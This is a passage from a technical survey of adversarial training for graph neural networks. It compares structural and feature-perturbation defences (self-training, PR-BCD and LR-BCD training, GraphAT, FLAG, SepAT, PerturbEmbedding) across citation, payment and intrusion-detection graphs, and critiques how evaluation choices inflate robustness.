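The gains reported in early experiments on adversarial training came largely from how the models were tested. Gosch and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies, including those of Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues, and all eight tested transductively, on nodes that were already in the training graph. A model can look robust in this setting without having learned to resist an attack. Later tests on unseen nodes still found substantial gains on most graphs, but only part of those gains came from the adversarial training itself.

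### Perfect robustness by memorisation

A transductive model can store the clean training graph and restore it before every prediction. Gosch and colleagues used this to prove two propositions. Let $R(f)$ be the share of test nodes that model $f$ misclassifies on the clean graph, and $R_{\text{adv}}(f)$ the highest such share over all graphs in the uncertainty set. Let $\tilde f$ be $f$ with the stored graph added.

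The predictions of $\tilde f$ don't depend on the graph it receives, so its error is the same under every attack:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f) = R(\tilde f) = R(f)$$

By the first proposition, if a GNN misclassifies 18% of the test nodes on the clean graph, its memorising version also misclassifies 18% under any attack, with no loss of clean accuracy.

The second proposition is that memorisation also solves the minimax problem of adversarial training. The attacker may always leave the graph alone, so $R_{\text{adv}}(f)$ is at least $R(f)$ for every model. If $f^*$ is the model with the lowest clean error, then

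$$R_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f^*) = R(f^*) = \min_f R(f) \le \min_f R_{\text{adv}}(f).$$

In the transductive setting, no adversarially trained model can do better than an ordinarily trained model that restores a stored copy of the clean graph. A good score in this setting is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to handle perturbed edges. The argument does not apply in the inductive setting, where the model has no clean copy of the test nodes to restore.

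### Robustness from pseudo-labels

Self-training unintentionally had an effect similar to building a lookup table into a GNN. In a transductive test, the unlabelled nodes that receive predicted labels (pseudo-labels) include the test nodes, and the predictions come from the clean graph. The final model therefore learns what an undefended model would have predicted for each test node before the attack.

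Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with self-training, with adversarial training and with both. The adversarial training used PGD attacks with a budget of 10% of the edges. Most of the robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could reduce robustness. They found the same pattern with other GNNs, with a 5% budget and on Citeseer.

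A more flexible model can exploit the pseudo-labels almost completely. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give each distance in the graph, with self-training and a budget that allowed as many node pairs to change as the graph has edges. Its accuracy on Cora was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.4% after a PR-BCD attack with the same budget. The lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks was 80.6%. According to Gosch and colleagues, the model behaved like a network that does not use edges and memorised which pseudo-label belonged to which node features. Near-perfect robustness under such a large budget suggests a flawed test, since an attacker with that budget could replace most of the graph.

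### Attacks that know the defence

Weak attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. Defences were usually tested on graphs perturbed to fool an ordinary GCN. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories and tested seven of them with adaptive attacks instead. They optimised these attacks against each defended model, with full knowledge of its parameters and defences.

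The adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. Robustness here is the area between a model's accuracy curve, as the attack budget rises, and the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN with well-chosen settings. SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation, did worst. Changing only 2% of the edges reduced its accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24%. Li and colleagues' spectral adversarial training truncates the graph in a similar way, so a convincing test would need an attack designed for truncation.

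Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of this comparison, as an earlier study of image defences had done, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to it directly. Adversarially trained GPRGNN is also easier to attack properly than many of the defences they tested, because it has no edge filter or other step that blocks the gradient. An attacker can run PR-BCD or LR-BCD on the trained model without modifying either attack.

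### Tests on unseen nodes

Gosch and colleagues ran these adaptive attacks in a fully inductive setting. On the smaller citation graphs, they drew 20 labelled training nodes and 20 validation nodes per class, plus a test set of 10% of all nodes. The remaining nodes stayed in the training graph without labels. They added the validation and test nodes only for evaluation, so the model could no longer learn anything about those nodes through self-training. Results are averages over three random splits.

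The attacker targets all test nodes at once. The budget is a percentage of half the sum of their degrees, so a 25% budget on Cora-ML allows about 0.7 edge changes per test node. PR-BCD has only this global budget, while LR-BCD also has local budgets.

On Citeseer, a 25% attack with LR-BCD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary GCN from 72.0% to 45.3%. The accuracy of a GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD at a 20% budget fell only from 73.7% to 70.1%. The two models differ in architecture, and only the second received self-training and adversarial training. The paper's appendix includes models that received only self-training, which makes it possible to separate the contributions. The table gives accuracy after the same 25% attack.

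| Graph | GCN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
| Cora | 47.9% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | 48.5% | 57.1% | 65.5% | 74.4% |
| Pubmed | 52.8% | 54.0% | 61.8% | 74.7% |

Averaged over the four graphs, changing the architecture adds 7.3 percentage points, self-training adds 8.8 and adversarial training adds 7.7. Adversarial training accounts for about a third of the total gain, though its contribution ranges from 2.4 points on Cora to 12.9 on Pubmed. These estimates are rough, because the standard errors on Citeseer are around four points and the adversarially trained GPRGNN kept 64.6% there in a separate set of runs, instead of 70.1%. The experiments also don't include a model with adversarial training but no self-training, so the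 effect of adversarial training alone on these graphs is unknown.

Adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy much. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered GPRGNN's accuracy by about half a point on Citeseer, kept it within a point on Cora and Cora-ML, and raised it by almost two points on Pubmed.

### Which models benefit

The gains from changing the architecture and the training method depend on each other. Replacing the GCN with GPRGNN adds 5.5 points on Citeseer under ordinary training, but 13.9 points with self-training and adversarial training. Adding adversarial training to a GCN that already uses self-training gains only 1.0 to 3.6 points across the four graphs. This fits Gosch and colleagues' explanation that a GCN can't change the weights it gives to a node's neighbours.

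Results for other models complicate that explanation. ChebNetII can also learn its filter, yet adversarial training added only about four points on Citeseer and Cora-ML and lowered accuracy by almost two on Cora. The largest gains went to the graph attention network (GAT), which computes a separate weight for each neighbour from the features of the two nodes. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack by 12 to 28 points over self-training alone. But before adversarial training, the GAT was well below the GCN on every graph, and on Citeseer it remained slightly below an adversarially trained GCN. Learnable weights evidently allow adversarial training to help, but they can also introduce a weakness that the training has to correct.

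Self-training also affects the comparison with other defences. Gosch and colleagues compared their models with Soft Median GDC, which they describe as the state of the art. It replaces the average over neighbours with a soft version of the median. Under the same attack, its accuracy was 61.5% on Citeseer, 62.7% on Cora and 65.5% on Cora-ML, well below that of adversarially trained GPRGNN. But Soft Median GDC had no self-training, and GPRGNN with self-training alone matched it on Cora-ML and beat it on the other two graphs. The experiments therefore don't show how Soft Median GDC would compare with GPRGNN that has both self-training and adversarial training if the two methods made equal use of unlabelled nodes.

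### The choice of training attack

On Citeseer, it helps to train with the attack the model will face. Under LR-BCD, GPRGNN scored 70.1% when trained with LR-BCD and 68.5% when trained with PR-BCD. Under PR-BCD, the LR-BCD-trained model scored 60.9% and the PR-BCD-trained model scored 64.3%. Gosch and colleagues take this as evidence that practitioners should choose the uncertainty set to suit the application.

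On the other three graphs (Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed), however, GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD did better against both attacks at the 25% budget than GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD, although its lead under the LR-BCD attack was only around two points. This makes sense because PR-BCD can produce every graph that LR-BCD can, and training against it pushes the model to rely less on neighbouring nodes. On Cora, training with PR-BCD also gave a clean accuracy 2.6 points lower than training with LR-BCD. Local budgets are therefore useful mainly for preserving what the model learns from the graph. They don't reliably give more protection, even against an attacker who has to respect them.

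### A larger graph

The gains were much smaller on arXiv, the largest of the citation graphs. All its training nodes have labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training from that of self-training. GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD at a 5% budget kept 55.9% accuracy under an LR-BCD attack of the same size, compared with 54.6% after ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy from 71.9% to 70.9%.

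Under the PR-BCD attack, the adversarially trained model did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every budget tested. At a 10% budget, accuracy was 50.3% with ordinary training, 48.4% after training with LR-BCD and 44.4% after training with PR-BCD. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph's structure is responsible, since changing just 1% or 2% of the edges, which is already a large number, was very effective.

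Some of the apparent harm may come from a weakness in the attack. A 1% PR-BCD attack left ordinary GPRGNN at 64.8% accuracy, while LR-BCD lowered it to 63.9%, even though PR-BCD could have chosen the same edges. PR-BCD therefore missed the strongest attack on the undefended model, so the model's true worst-case accuracy is lower than its PR-BCD score. This can happen because PR-BCD never samples most of the node pairs in so large a graph.

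### Graphs with low homophily

Most links in the four smaller citation graphs join nodes with the same label, but Gosch and colleagues also tested a two-community graph in which only about 19% do. Before any attack, a GCN classified 62.0% of that graph's nodes correctly, while GPRGNN reached 86.5% because it can learn a filter that suits such heterophilic graphs. A 25% LR-BCD attack reduced GPRGNN's accuracy to 59.6% without adversarial training and to 67.0% with it. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by one point.

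On Squirrel, a heterophilic graph of linked Wikipedia pages, adversarial training caused a proportionally larger loss of clean accuracy. It lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy from 40.0% to 37.8%, but raised its accuracy under the 25% attack from 28.4% to 33.8%. The ordinary GCN had the highest clean accuracy, 42.0%, but fell to 15.8% under attack. A user who expects no attack would therefore lose 4.2 points by choosing the adversarially trained GPRGNN over the GCN. With PR-BCD for both training and testing, GPRGNN's accuracy after the attack rose from 15.3% to 28.9%, although the standard error of 9.1 points makes the size of that gain uncertain.

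On WikiCS, whose neighbourhoods mix classes more than those of the citation graphs, the protection depended strongly on the attack. Adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 49.7% to 62.8% against LR-BCD at 25%, but only from 50.0% to 54.1% against PR-BCD.

### Certified accuracy

An attack can only give an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack might do more damage. A certificate gives a lower limit, by proving that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. Gosch and colleagues used sparse smoothing, a certificate that treats the GNN as a black box. It works in three steps:

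1. Draw many random copies of the graph. In each copy, every existing edge disappears with probability 0.6 and every absent edge appears with probability 0.01.
2. Classify the node in each copy and take the majority vote as the prediction.
3. If the majority is large enough, calculate how many added or deleted edges could not overturn it.

The guarantee is based on 100,000 sampled copies and has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes whose prediction is both correct and guaranteed.

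On Citeseer, an ordinary GCN had a certified accuracy of 1.7% against three added edges and 4.8% against five deleted ones. An ordinary GPRGNN reached 44.1% and 46.1%, and a GPRGNN with LR-BCD adversarial training and self-training reached 69.1% and 69.8%. Soft Median GDC fell between the two GPRGNN models, at about 62% in both cases. The certified experiments include no model with self-training alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to adversarial training.

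In the random copies of Cora-ML, more than nine in ten of a node's neighbours are random, even though the probability of adding an edge is only 0.01. The graph has 2,810 nodes, so each node gains about 28 random neighbours and keeps, on average, only about 2.3 of its 5.7 real ones. The certificate favours models that can classify a node despite its neighbours, and a network that ignored the edges would have every correct prediction certified. This probably explains why training with PR-BCD, which suppresses the use of edges, gave a certified accuracy of 79.0% against three added edges on Cora-ML, compared with 74.1% for LR-BCD.

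### Money laundering and repeated payments

More recent studies have applied adversarial training beyond citation graphs. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, October 2026) applies it to payment networks. Two accounts may exchange many payments, each with its own amount and time, so the network is a multigraph, in which several edges can join the same pair of nodes. An adjacency matrix has one entry per pair, so it can't single out one payment. Heijmans and colleagues therefore perturb an incidence matrix, which has one column per payment. For each payment, their version of PR-BCD learns a probability of redirecting it and a distribution over possible new receivers. The sender and the total number of payments stay the same.

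The synthetic experiments use separate random graphs for training, validation and testing, each with 8,192 nodes and about 49,000 edges. The GNN has to detect whether each node takes part in any of 11 patterns that resemble laundering schemes, such as cycles of payments. Performance is measured by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), averaged over the patterns. On unaltered graphs, the undefended and adversarially trained models all scored about 99%. Redirecting 10% of the edges cut the score to 80% for the undefended model and about 88% for the adversarially trained ones, so adversarial training prevented roughly two-fifths of the loss. Training against changes to only 0.5% of the edges gave most of this benefit.

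The loss varied widely between patterns. In the undefended model, detection of cycles of five or six payments fell from near-perfect to below 60%, while detection of some other patterns fell only a little. Two of the 11 patterns count or follow a node's outgoing edges, which the attack is designed to leave almost unchanged. If detection of these two didn't fall at all, the average loss on the other nine was about 23 points, compared with 19 across all 11.

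The original labels may also be wrong for the altered graph, because redirecting a payment can break the cycle that a label is based on. In the stated objective, the attack still compares predictions with those labels. If the evaluation also uses them, some of the measured errors may be correct predictions for the altered graph. The same problem arose in the previous section for nodes whose whole neighbourhood an attacker replaces.

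The second set of experiments avoids this problem. It uses the IBM anti-money-laundering benchmark, a realistic simulation in which the GNN classifies each payment as licit or illicit. The attacker may redirect only illicit payments, and only to other criminal accounts, so the payments remain illicit. Redirecting up to 5% of the illicit payments lowered PR-AUC by less than 5%, and redirecting half of them lowered it by up to 20%. After adversarial training with a redirection budget of 20%, redirecting half of the illicit payments lowered PR-AUC about as little as random redirection did on the undefended model. Adversarial training changed PR-AUC on clean data by at most 1.3 points.

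The training budget mattered more here than on the synthetic graphs. On the version of the benchmark with more illicit payments, a model trained with a 10% budget kept losing accuracy as the attack grew beyond that level, while the accuracy of the model trained with a 20% budget levelled off. These results come from one trained model per setting, attacked three times, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

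### Intrusion detection without an inner attack

*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, posted August 2026) reports larger gains from a simpler method. In this study, computers are nodes, traffic flows are edges, and a GNN learns to recognise malicious flows. An intruder who controls one computer can hide malicious flows by sending harmless traffic to other computers, which changes the neighbourhood of the malicious flows.

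The defence trains on clean data for 100 epochs, then for another 100 epochs adds copies of benign flows with both endpoints moved to computers with very few connections. The number of copies increases every 20 epochs. Galli and colleagues call this adversarial training, but it has no inner maximisation, so the altered flows don't depend on the current model's weaknesses. The method is closer to data augmentation designed around an expected attack.

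Its best result came on traffic from the Menti botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The ordinary model detected every malicious flow on clean data. When the compromised machines sent benign flows to random hosts, its average detection rate over five attack sizes fell to 0.027, compared with 0.926 for the hardened model. The ordinary model's rate must have been below 14% even at the smallest attack size, a single added flow.

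Gains were also clear for several other kinds of malicious traffic, but not all, and no hardened model detected everything. On clean data, the average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, rose slightly, from 0.959 to 0.962 on one data set and from 0.994 to 0.995 on the other.

These figures measure protection against attackers who can't see the model's predictions and don't know how it was trained. The most damaging test attack also resembles the training data, since both add benign flows to the graph. An attacker who knew the defence could choose which hosts to contact, for example by avoiding those with few connections. The IBM results come from a harder test in this respect, because Heijmans and colleagues optimised their attack against the trained model.

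### How evaluation choices change the results

The May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, with more than 453,000 experiments, shows how much results can vary even when the attack and defence stay the same. One factor is the choice of target nodes, which the first section described for undefended models. A defence tested on high-degree nodes could appear strong simply because their predictions were hard to flip.

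Tuning the attacked model also affected its robustness. Many studies attack a model with fixed settings, but Ngo and colleagues chose the settings by validation accuracy, as a practitioner would. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally more vulnerable. For one combination of attack and GNN, the misclassification rates of tuned and untuned models differed by 15.27% on average. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made models more robust.

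The main results for defended models cover GNNGuard, GRAND and RUNG, none of which relies on adversarial training against edge changes. GNNGuard, which filters out edges between dissimilar nodes, had the lowest misclassification rate on the homophilic graphs, about 5% when the attacker could change one edge per target before testing. On Chameleon, a heterophilic graph, it removed every edge, so no attack could change a prediction. GPRGNN approached the same trivial robustness when it trained without local budgets.

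Ngo and colleagues left out fully adaptive attacks on the defences to model attackers and defenders who don't know each other's methods. Their own baseline suggests that this makes the defences look stronger. The baseline changes edges using only node degrees and features, without gradients. It was the most effective attack in 19 of 45 tests in which defended models were attacked after training. If such a simple method often beats optimised attacks, those attacks probably target weaknesses that the defended models no longer have. Mujkanovic and colleagues had earlier attacked seven defences adaptively, including GNNGuard and GRAND, and found both less robust than reported.

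Gosch and colleagues avoid two of these problems by attacking all test nodes together and optimising the attack against the defended model. However, they did not tune each model separately. Their GCN had two layers, 64 hidden units and a fixed dropout rate on every graph except arXiv. Mujkanovic and colleagues adjusted the undefended GCN to make it more robust at the same clean accuracy before comparing it with any defence. A similar adjustment could raise the values in the first column of the table above and narrow the gap to the adversarially trained models.

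## Adversarial training on node features, embeddings and weights

Node features, hidden embeddings and weights, unlike edges, can change by small amounts, so an attack can perturb them with plain gradient steps. Many methods therefore perturb these quantities during training and leave the edges unchanged, but their uncertainty sets then contain little or no structural change. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from ordinary test data. The clearest gains under structural shift come from a 2026 method that perturbs the embeddings of whole graphs.

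### What a feature perturbation can imitate

Without its non-linear function, one GCN layer computes $H = \hat{A}XW$, where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix with self-loops, $X$ holds the node features and $W$ holds the weights. Adding $\Delta_A$ to $\hat{A}$ by editing edges changes the output by $\Delta_A XW$, and adding $\Delta_X$ to $X$ changes it by $\hat{A}\Delta_X W$. If $\hat{A}$ is invertible, the feature change $\Delta_X = \hat{A}^{-1}\Delta_A X$ has the same effect as the edge change.

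Feature changes match edge changes only in the first layer, because the second layer uses the graph again. After an edge change, the second layer averages over the new neighbours, but after a feature change it still averages over the old ones. A feature change also spreads to all of a node's neighbours in proportions determined by the node degrees, and in a two-layer network it reaches nodes at most two steps away. An attacker who edits edges, however, can link a node to any other node in the graph.

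The size of a feature perturbation also limits which structural changes it can match. If each feature can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the average over a neighbourhood also moves by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose a node and its three neighbours all score +1. Adding a neighbour with a score of −1 lowers the average over the node and its neighbours from 1 to 0.6, so a feature perturbation needs $\varepsilon = 0.4$ to have the same effect. If the new neighbour scores −5 instead, the average falls to −0.2. Matching that requires $\varepsilon = 1.2$, which is enough to flip the sign of every original score.

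Homophily shift is especially hard to imitate by changing node features. In the two-class model of Bao and colleagues, the classes have feature centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. When homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the average feature of a node's neighbours moves from $0.6\mu$ to $-0.6\mu$ in the first class and from $-0.6\mu$ to $0.6\mu$ in the second. To produce both changes on the original edges, the two classes would have to swap feature centres. This would also change each node's own features, which a real homophily shift does not do. A fall in degree is easier to imitate because, in this model, it mainly makes the neighbours' average noisier.

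### GraphAT: perturbing a node away from its neighbours

Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, start from the assumption that connected nodes should receive similar predictions. Their method, GraphAT, looks for the small feature change that makes a node's prediction differ most from those of its neighbours:

$$r_i = \arg\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{j\in N(i)} d\big(f(x_i+r),\, f(x_j)\big)$$

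Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for node $i$, and $d$ measures the difference between two predictions, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. GraphAT approximates the maximum with a single gradient step, $r_i \approx \varepsilon\, g_i/\lVert g_i\rVert$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the sum with respect to $x_i$. The model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \beta\sum_i\sum_{j\in N(i)} d\big(f(x_i+r_i),\, f(x_j)\big).$$

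The second term needs no labels, so it covers every node in the graph. An extended version, GraphVAT, adds a perturbation that moves a node's prediction away from its label, or from the model's current prediction if the node is unlabelled.

On ordinary test data, GraphAT raised a GCN's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.4% on Citeseer, from 81.4% to 82.5% on Cora and from 61.2% to 62.3% on the knowledge graph NELL. The comparison with neighbours seems to matter on the citation graphs, since accuracy on Cora fell to 79.3% when Feng and colleagues used only the other perturbation, which ignores neighbours. GraphVAT's gains were most consistent for nodes with one or two neighbours.

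Feng and colleagues also ran one test of GraphAT on attacked data. A feature perturbation of size 0.01 reduced the ordinary GCN's accuracy by 21.1% on Citeseer and 6.6% on Cora, in relative terms, and the GraphAT model's by 4.1% and 1.6%. But they used the same attack that GraphAT trains against, and the test nodes were in the training graph. They did not attack the edges or test on shifted graphs.

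The method could even hurt performance under homophily shift. Its extra term rewards agreement between linked nodes, whether or not they share a label, so the model relies more on the homophily of the training graph.

### FLAG: reusing the gradients

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, used adversarial perturbations to raise accuracy on ordinary test data, with no attacker in mind. Standard adversarial training takes several ascent steps on the features and updates the weights using only the final perturbation. Each step, however, already involves a backward pass through the network, which can supply the gradient for the weights as well. FLAG, short for Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs, uses these gradients:

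1. Start with uniform random noise $\delta_0$ between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ on every feature.
2. Compute the loss on $X+\delta_{t-1}$, and obtain its gradients with respect to both the weights and the noise.
3. Store the weight gradient and update the noise by $\delta_t = \delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$.
4. After $M$ passes, update the weights once with the average of the stored gradients:

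$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}),\, y\big)$$

The learning rate is $\tau$, and Kong and colleagues use $M = 3$. FLAG does not project the noise, but the number of steps still limits its size. A feature can move by up to $\alpha$ in the first pass, $2\alpha$ in the second and $3\alpha$ in the third. The model thus trains on a mixture of mild and stronger perturbations, not only on the worst one found. Unlabelled nodes can have a larger $\alpha$ than labelled ones. Where the raw features are discrete, as in molecules, FLAG perturbs their continuous embeddings.

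Kong and colleagues tested FLAG on the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of large graph data sets, and it raised scores in 30 of 34 combinations of model and data set. A graph attention network improved from 79.45% to 81.76% on a product graph. On the link-prediction data set ogbl-ddi, a GCN's Hits@20, which measures how many true links rank near the top, rose from 37.1% to 51.4%. Many gains were much smaller, such as 0.3 points for a GCN on arXiv. On a protein graph that has no node features of its own, FLAG lowered the scores of a GCN and of GraphSAGE, another common GNN, by about one point each.

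The results also suggest that FLAG works mainly as general regularisation. It improved a plain network that ignores edges from 61.1% to 62.4% on the products graph. A more thorough search for the worst case did not help, as standard adversarial training with eight steps reached 80.96% with the graph attention network, below FLAG with three steps. Kong and colleagues suspect that the benefit depends on discrete features. When they added Gaussian noise to Cora's word features to make them continuous, a simpler one-step adversarial method went from helping the GCN to harming it.

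Kong and colleagues do not test FLAG on attacked data. They cite some natural shift in the benchmark's standard test sets as a motivation, but they do not compare performance on shifted and unshifted test data, so their results can't show whether FLAG narrows the gap.

### SepAT: the worst perturbation in closed form

GraphAT and FLAG search for a perturbation with gradients. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, show that a simplified GCN needs no search. They remove the non-linear functions, so that a feature change $\Delta X$ moves the output of an $L$-layer GCN by $\hat{A}^L\Delta X W$, where $W$ is now the product of all the weight matrices. The attacker may choose any $\Delta X$ whose squared entries sum to at most $\gamma$. The theorem states that the following choice maximises the size of the output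 change, measured by the spectral norm:

$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\; s\, w_1^\top, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{d_i+1}{\sum_j (d_j+1)}}$$

Here $d_i+1$ is the degree of node $i$ with its self-link counted, and $w_1$ is the leading left singular vector of $W$, the feature direction that $W$ amplifies most. The perturbation has rank one, so every node moves in the same direction. The distance it moves is proportional to $\sqrt{d_i+1}$, so a node with seven neighbours moves twice as far as a node with one. Mafi and colleagues call this result a separation principle because the graph alone determines the distances and the weights alone determine the direction.

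A short argument shows why this is the maximum. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so

$$\lVert\hat{A}^L\Delta X W\rVert \le \lVert\hat{A}\rVert^L\, \lVert\Delta X\rVert\, \lVert W\rVert \le 1\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}\cdot\sigma_1,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $W$. The normalisation of $\hat{A}$ makes its norm exactly 1. The vector $s$ reaches this limit because $\hat{A}s = s$, so the pattern passes through any number of layers without shrinking. Other patterns fade as the layers average them out. The direction $w_1$ reaches the limit for $W$ in the same way.

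The theorem assumes an undirected, connected graph and an attacker who can change every node, limited only in the total change. It defines the worst perturbation as the one that moves the outputs furthest, which need not cause the most errors. This perturbation ignores the labels and pushes all nodes in the same direction, although a stronger attack might push each class in a different direction.

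The linear optimum also ignores the non-linear functions, so it is not in general an upper bound on the output change in the real network, although Mafi and colleagues state that it is. Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and an output that adds the two. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the network computes the absolute value of the input. The product of its weight matrices is zero, so no perturbation changes the output of the linear version.

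The training method, SepAT, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{|V_L|}\sum_{u\in V_L}\ \sum_{\pm}\big\lVert f(X\pm\Delta X^*)_u - f(X)_u\big\rVert^2$$

The sum covers the labelled nodes $V_L$ and uses both signs, because ReLU responds differently to positive and negative changes. The method recomputes $w_1$ after each weight update but keeps $s$ fixed. Mafi and colleagues increase the perturbation's size gradually over the first 50 epochs to avoid unstable training. They rejected the simpler option of penalising $\sigma_1$ because shrinking the weights reduces the score differences between classes by the same factor as the effect of the attack.

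The table shows the accuracy of a two-layer GCN before and after the closed-form attack, which uses whichever sign does more damage. The total size of the perturbation is 10, which on Cora is a root-mean-square change of about 0.19 per node.

| Graph | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
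| CiteSeer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

Averaged over five attack sizes, the gain was 23.4 points on Cora, 15.1 on CiteSeer and 1.6 on PubMed. The PubMed gain was smaller than the 2.2-point loss of clean accuracy there. Mafi and colleagues attribute the weak PubMed result to SepAT covering only the direction $w_1$ and not the allocation across nodes. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the penalty, which uses the full perturbation, including $s$.

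These gains are probably an upper limit on the protection, since SepAT was tested only against the closed-form attack it had trained on. In separate experiments on undefended GCNs, a 40-step gradient attack of the same size lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on Cora and 24.1 on CiteSeer, compared with 17.2 and 12.5 for the closed-form attack. The gradient attack also did more damage on PubMed and Cora-ML, but less on three small heterophilic graphs. Mafi and colleagues did not test SepAT against adaptive attacks, edge changes or shifted data.

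### Perturbing embeddings and weights

A change to the edges, features or weights alters the network's hidden embeddings, so a method could perturb the embeddings directly. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with PerturbEmbedding, which replaces $H^{(l)}$ with $H^{(l)}+\Delta_H$, and describes edge, feature and weight perturbations as special cases. This is true of the individual changes, because each one produces some $\Delta_H$, but the uncertainty sets differ. As in spectral adversarial training, a limit on the size of $\Delta_H$ does not limit the number of edges it represents.

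One version of the method adds random noise to the embeddings, and the other trains a second network to generate perturbations that raise the loss. In the GCN and the graph attention network, both versions perturb only the first layer's output.

Adversarial weight perturbation applies the same idea to the model's parameters:

$$\min_W\ \max_{\lVert\Delta_W\rVert\le\rho} L(W+\Delta_W)$$

The aim is to find a flat minimum, a region of weights where small changes hardly raise the loss, in the hope that the model will also handle new data better. The connection with structural change is weak. In one layer, a weight perturbation $\Delta_W$ changes the output by $\hat{A}X\Delta_W$, which applies the same transformation at every node, whereas changing one edge mainly affects the two nodes it joins.

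Yang and colleagues compared several methods on ordinary test data, using the same GCN. They label one method VAT in their results table but identify it as GraphAT in the text.

| Training method | What it perturbs | Cora | Citeseer | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing | 87.3% | 76.7% | 64.6% | 50.7% |
| GraphAT | features | 88.4% | 78.2% | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| FLAG | features | 87.5% | 75.5% | 66.5% | 50.1% |
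| Xu and colleagues | edges | 87.8% | 78.0% | 59.7% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | weights | 88.0% | 76.1% | 47.2% | 31.6% |
| PerturbEmbedding, random | embeddings | 88.1% | 78.0% | 67.9% | 51.1% |
| PerturbEmbedding, adversarial | embeddings | 87.8% | 78.6% | 68.5% | 56.5% |

On Cora, every method helped by about a point or less, and most of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The differences were much larger on Chameleon and Squirrel, the two heterophilic graphs. GraphAT lost almost 23 points on Squirrel, as one would expect of a method that trains linked nodes to have similar predictions. FLAG stayed within two points of ordinary training on all four graphs.

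The results for weight perturbation are less conclusive. When Yang and colleagues tested an existing weighted, truncated version, it lost 17 points on Chameleon, while their own version, which also perturbs the weights adversarially, gained three. The details of the method evidently matter more than the choice to perturb weights.

PerturbEmbedding's advantage doesn't depend much on finding a worst-case perturbation. Across 21 combinations of model and data set, the random version did better in 11 and the adversarial version in 10. In the main comparison with other methods, Yang and colleagues report the higher-scoring version for each graph, which slightly favours PerturbEmbedding.

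Yang and colleagues also tested PerturbEmbedding on altered graphs. They added up to 30% random edges to Citeseer and Chameleon, and report that it outperformed the other perturbation methods. This is a mild test, since a GCN can tolerate many random edges without any defence. They also attacked 5% of the edges in Cora, Citeseer and Chameleon, but present those results only as charts.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation under structural shift

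Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also minimises the highest loss within a small region around the current weights. Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, adapt it to graph-level prediction, but perturb representations instead of weights. They measure stability by the robust radius, the largest perturbation of an input that can't change the model's prediction. A common approximation is

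$$r(x) \approx \frac{g(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x g(x)\rVert},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. If the gap is 2 and its gradient has length 4, the radius is about 0.5. In their experiments, the radius shrank as training continued, and accuracy on shifted test graphs peaked and then fell.

Their method, E2A, first trains a GNN normally, along with a second network that learns to generate realistic embeddings for each class. The second network turns a random vector $z$ into an embedding of a whole graph. E2A then changes $z$ in small steps to raise the energy,

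$$E = -\log\sum_c \exp(S_c),$$

where $S_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. The energy is high when all the scores are low, which often happens on unfamiliar data. Finally, E2A fine-tunes the model to give the altered embeddings the correct label and an energy similar to that of the training graphs. Because the generator has learned what typical embeddings look like, the altered ones should stay more realistic than those produced by adding noise directly.

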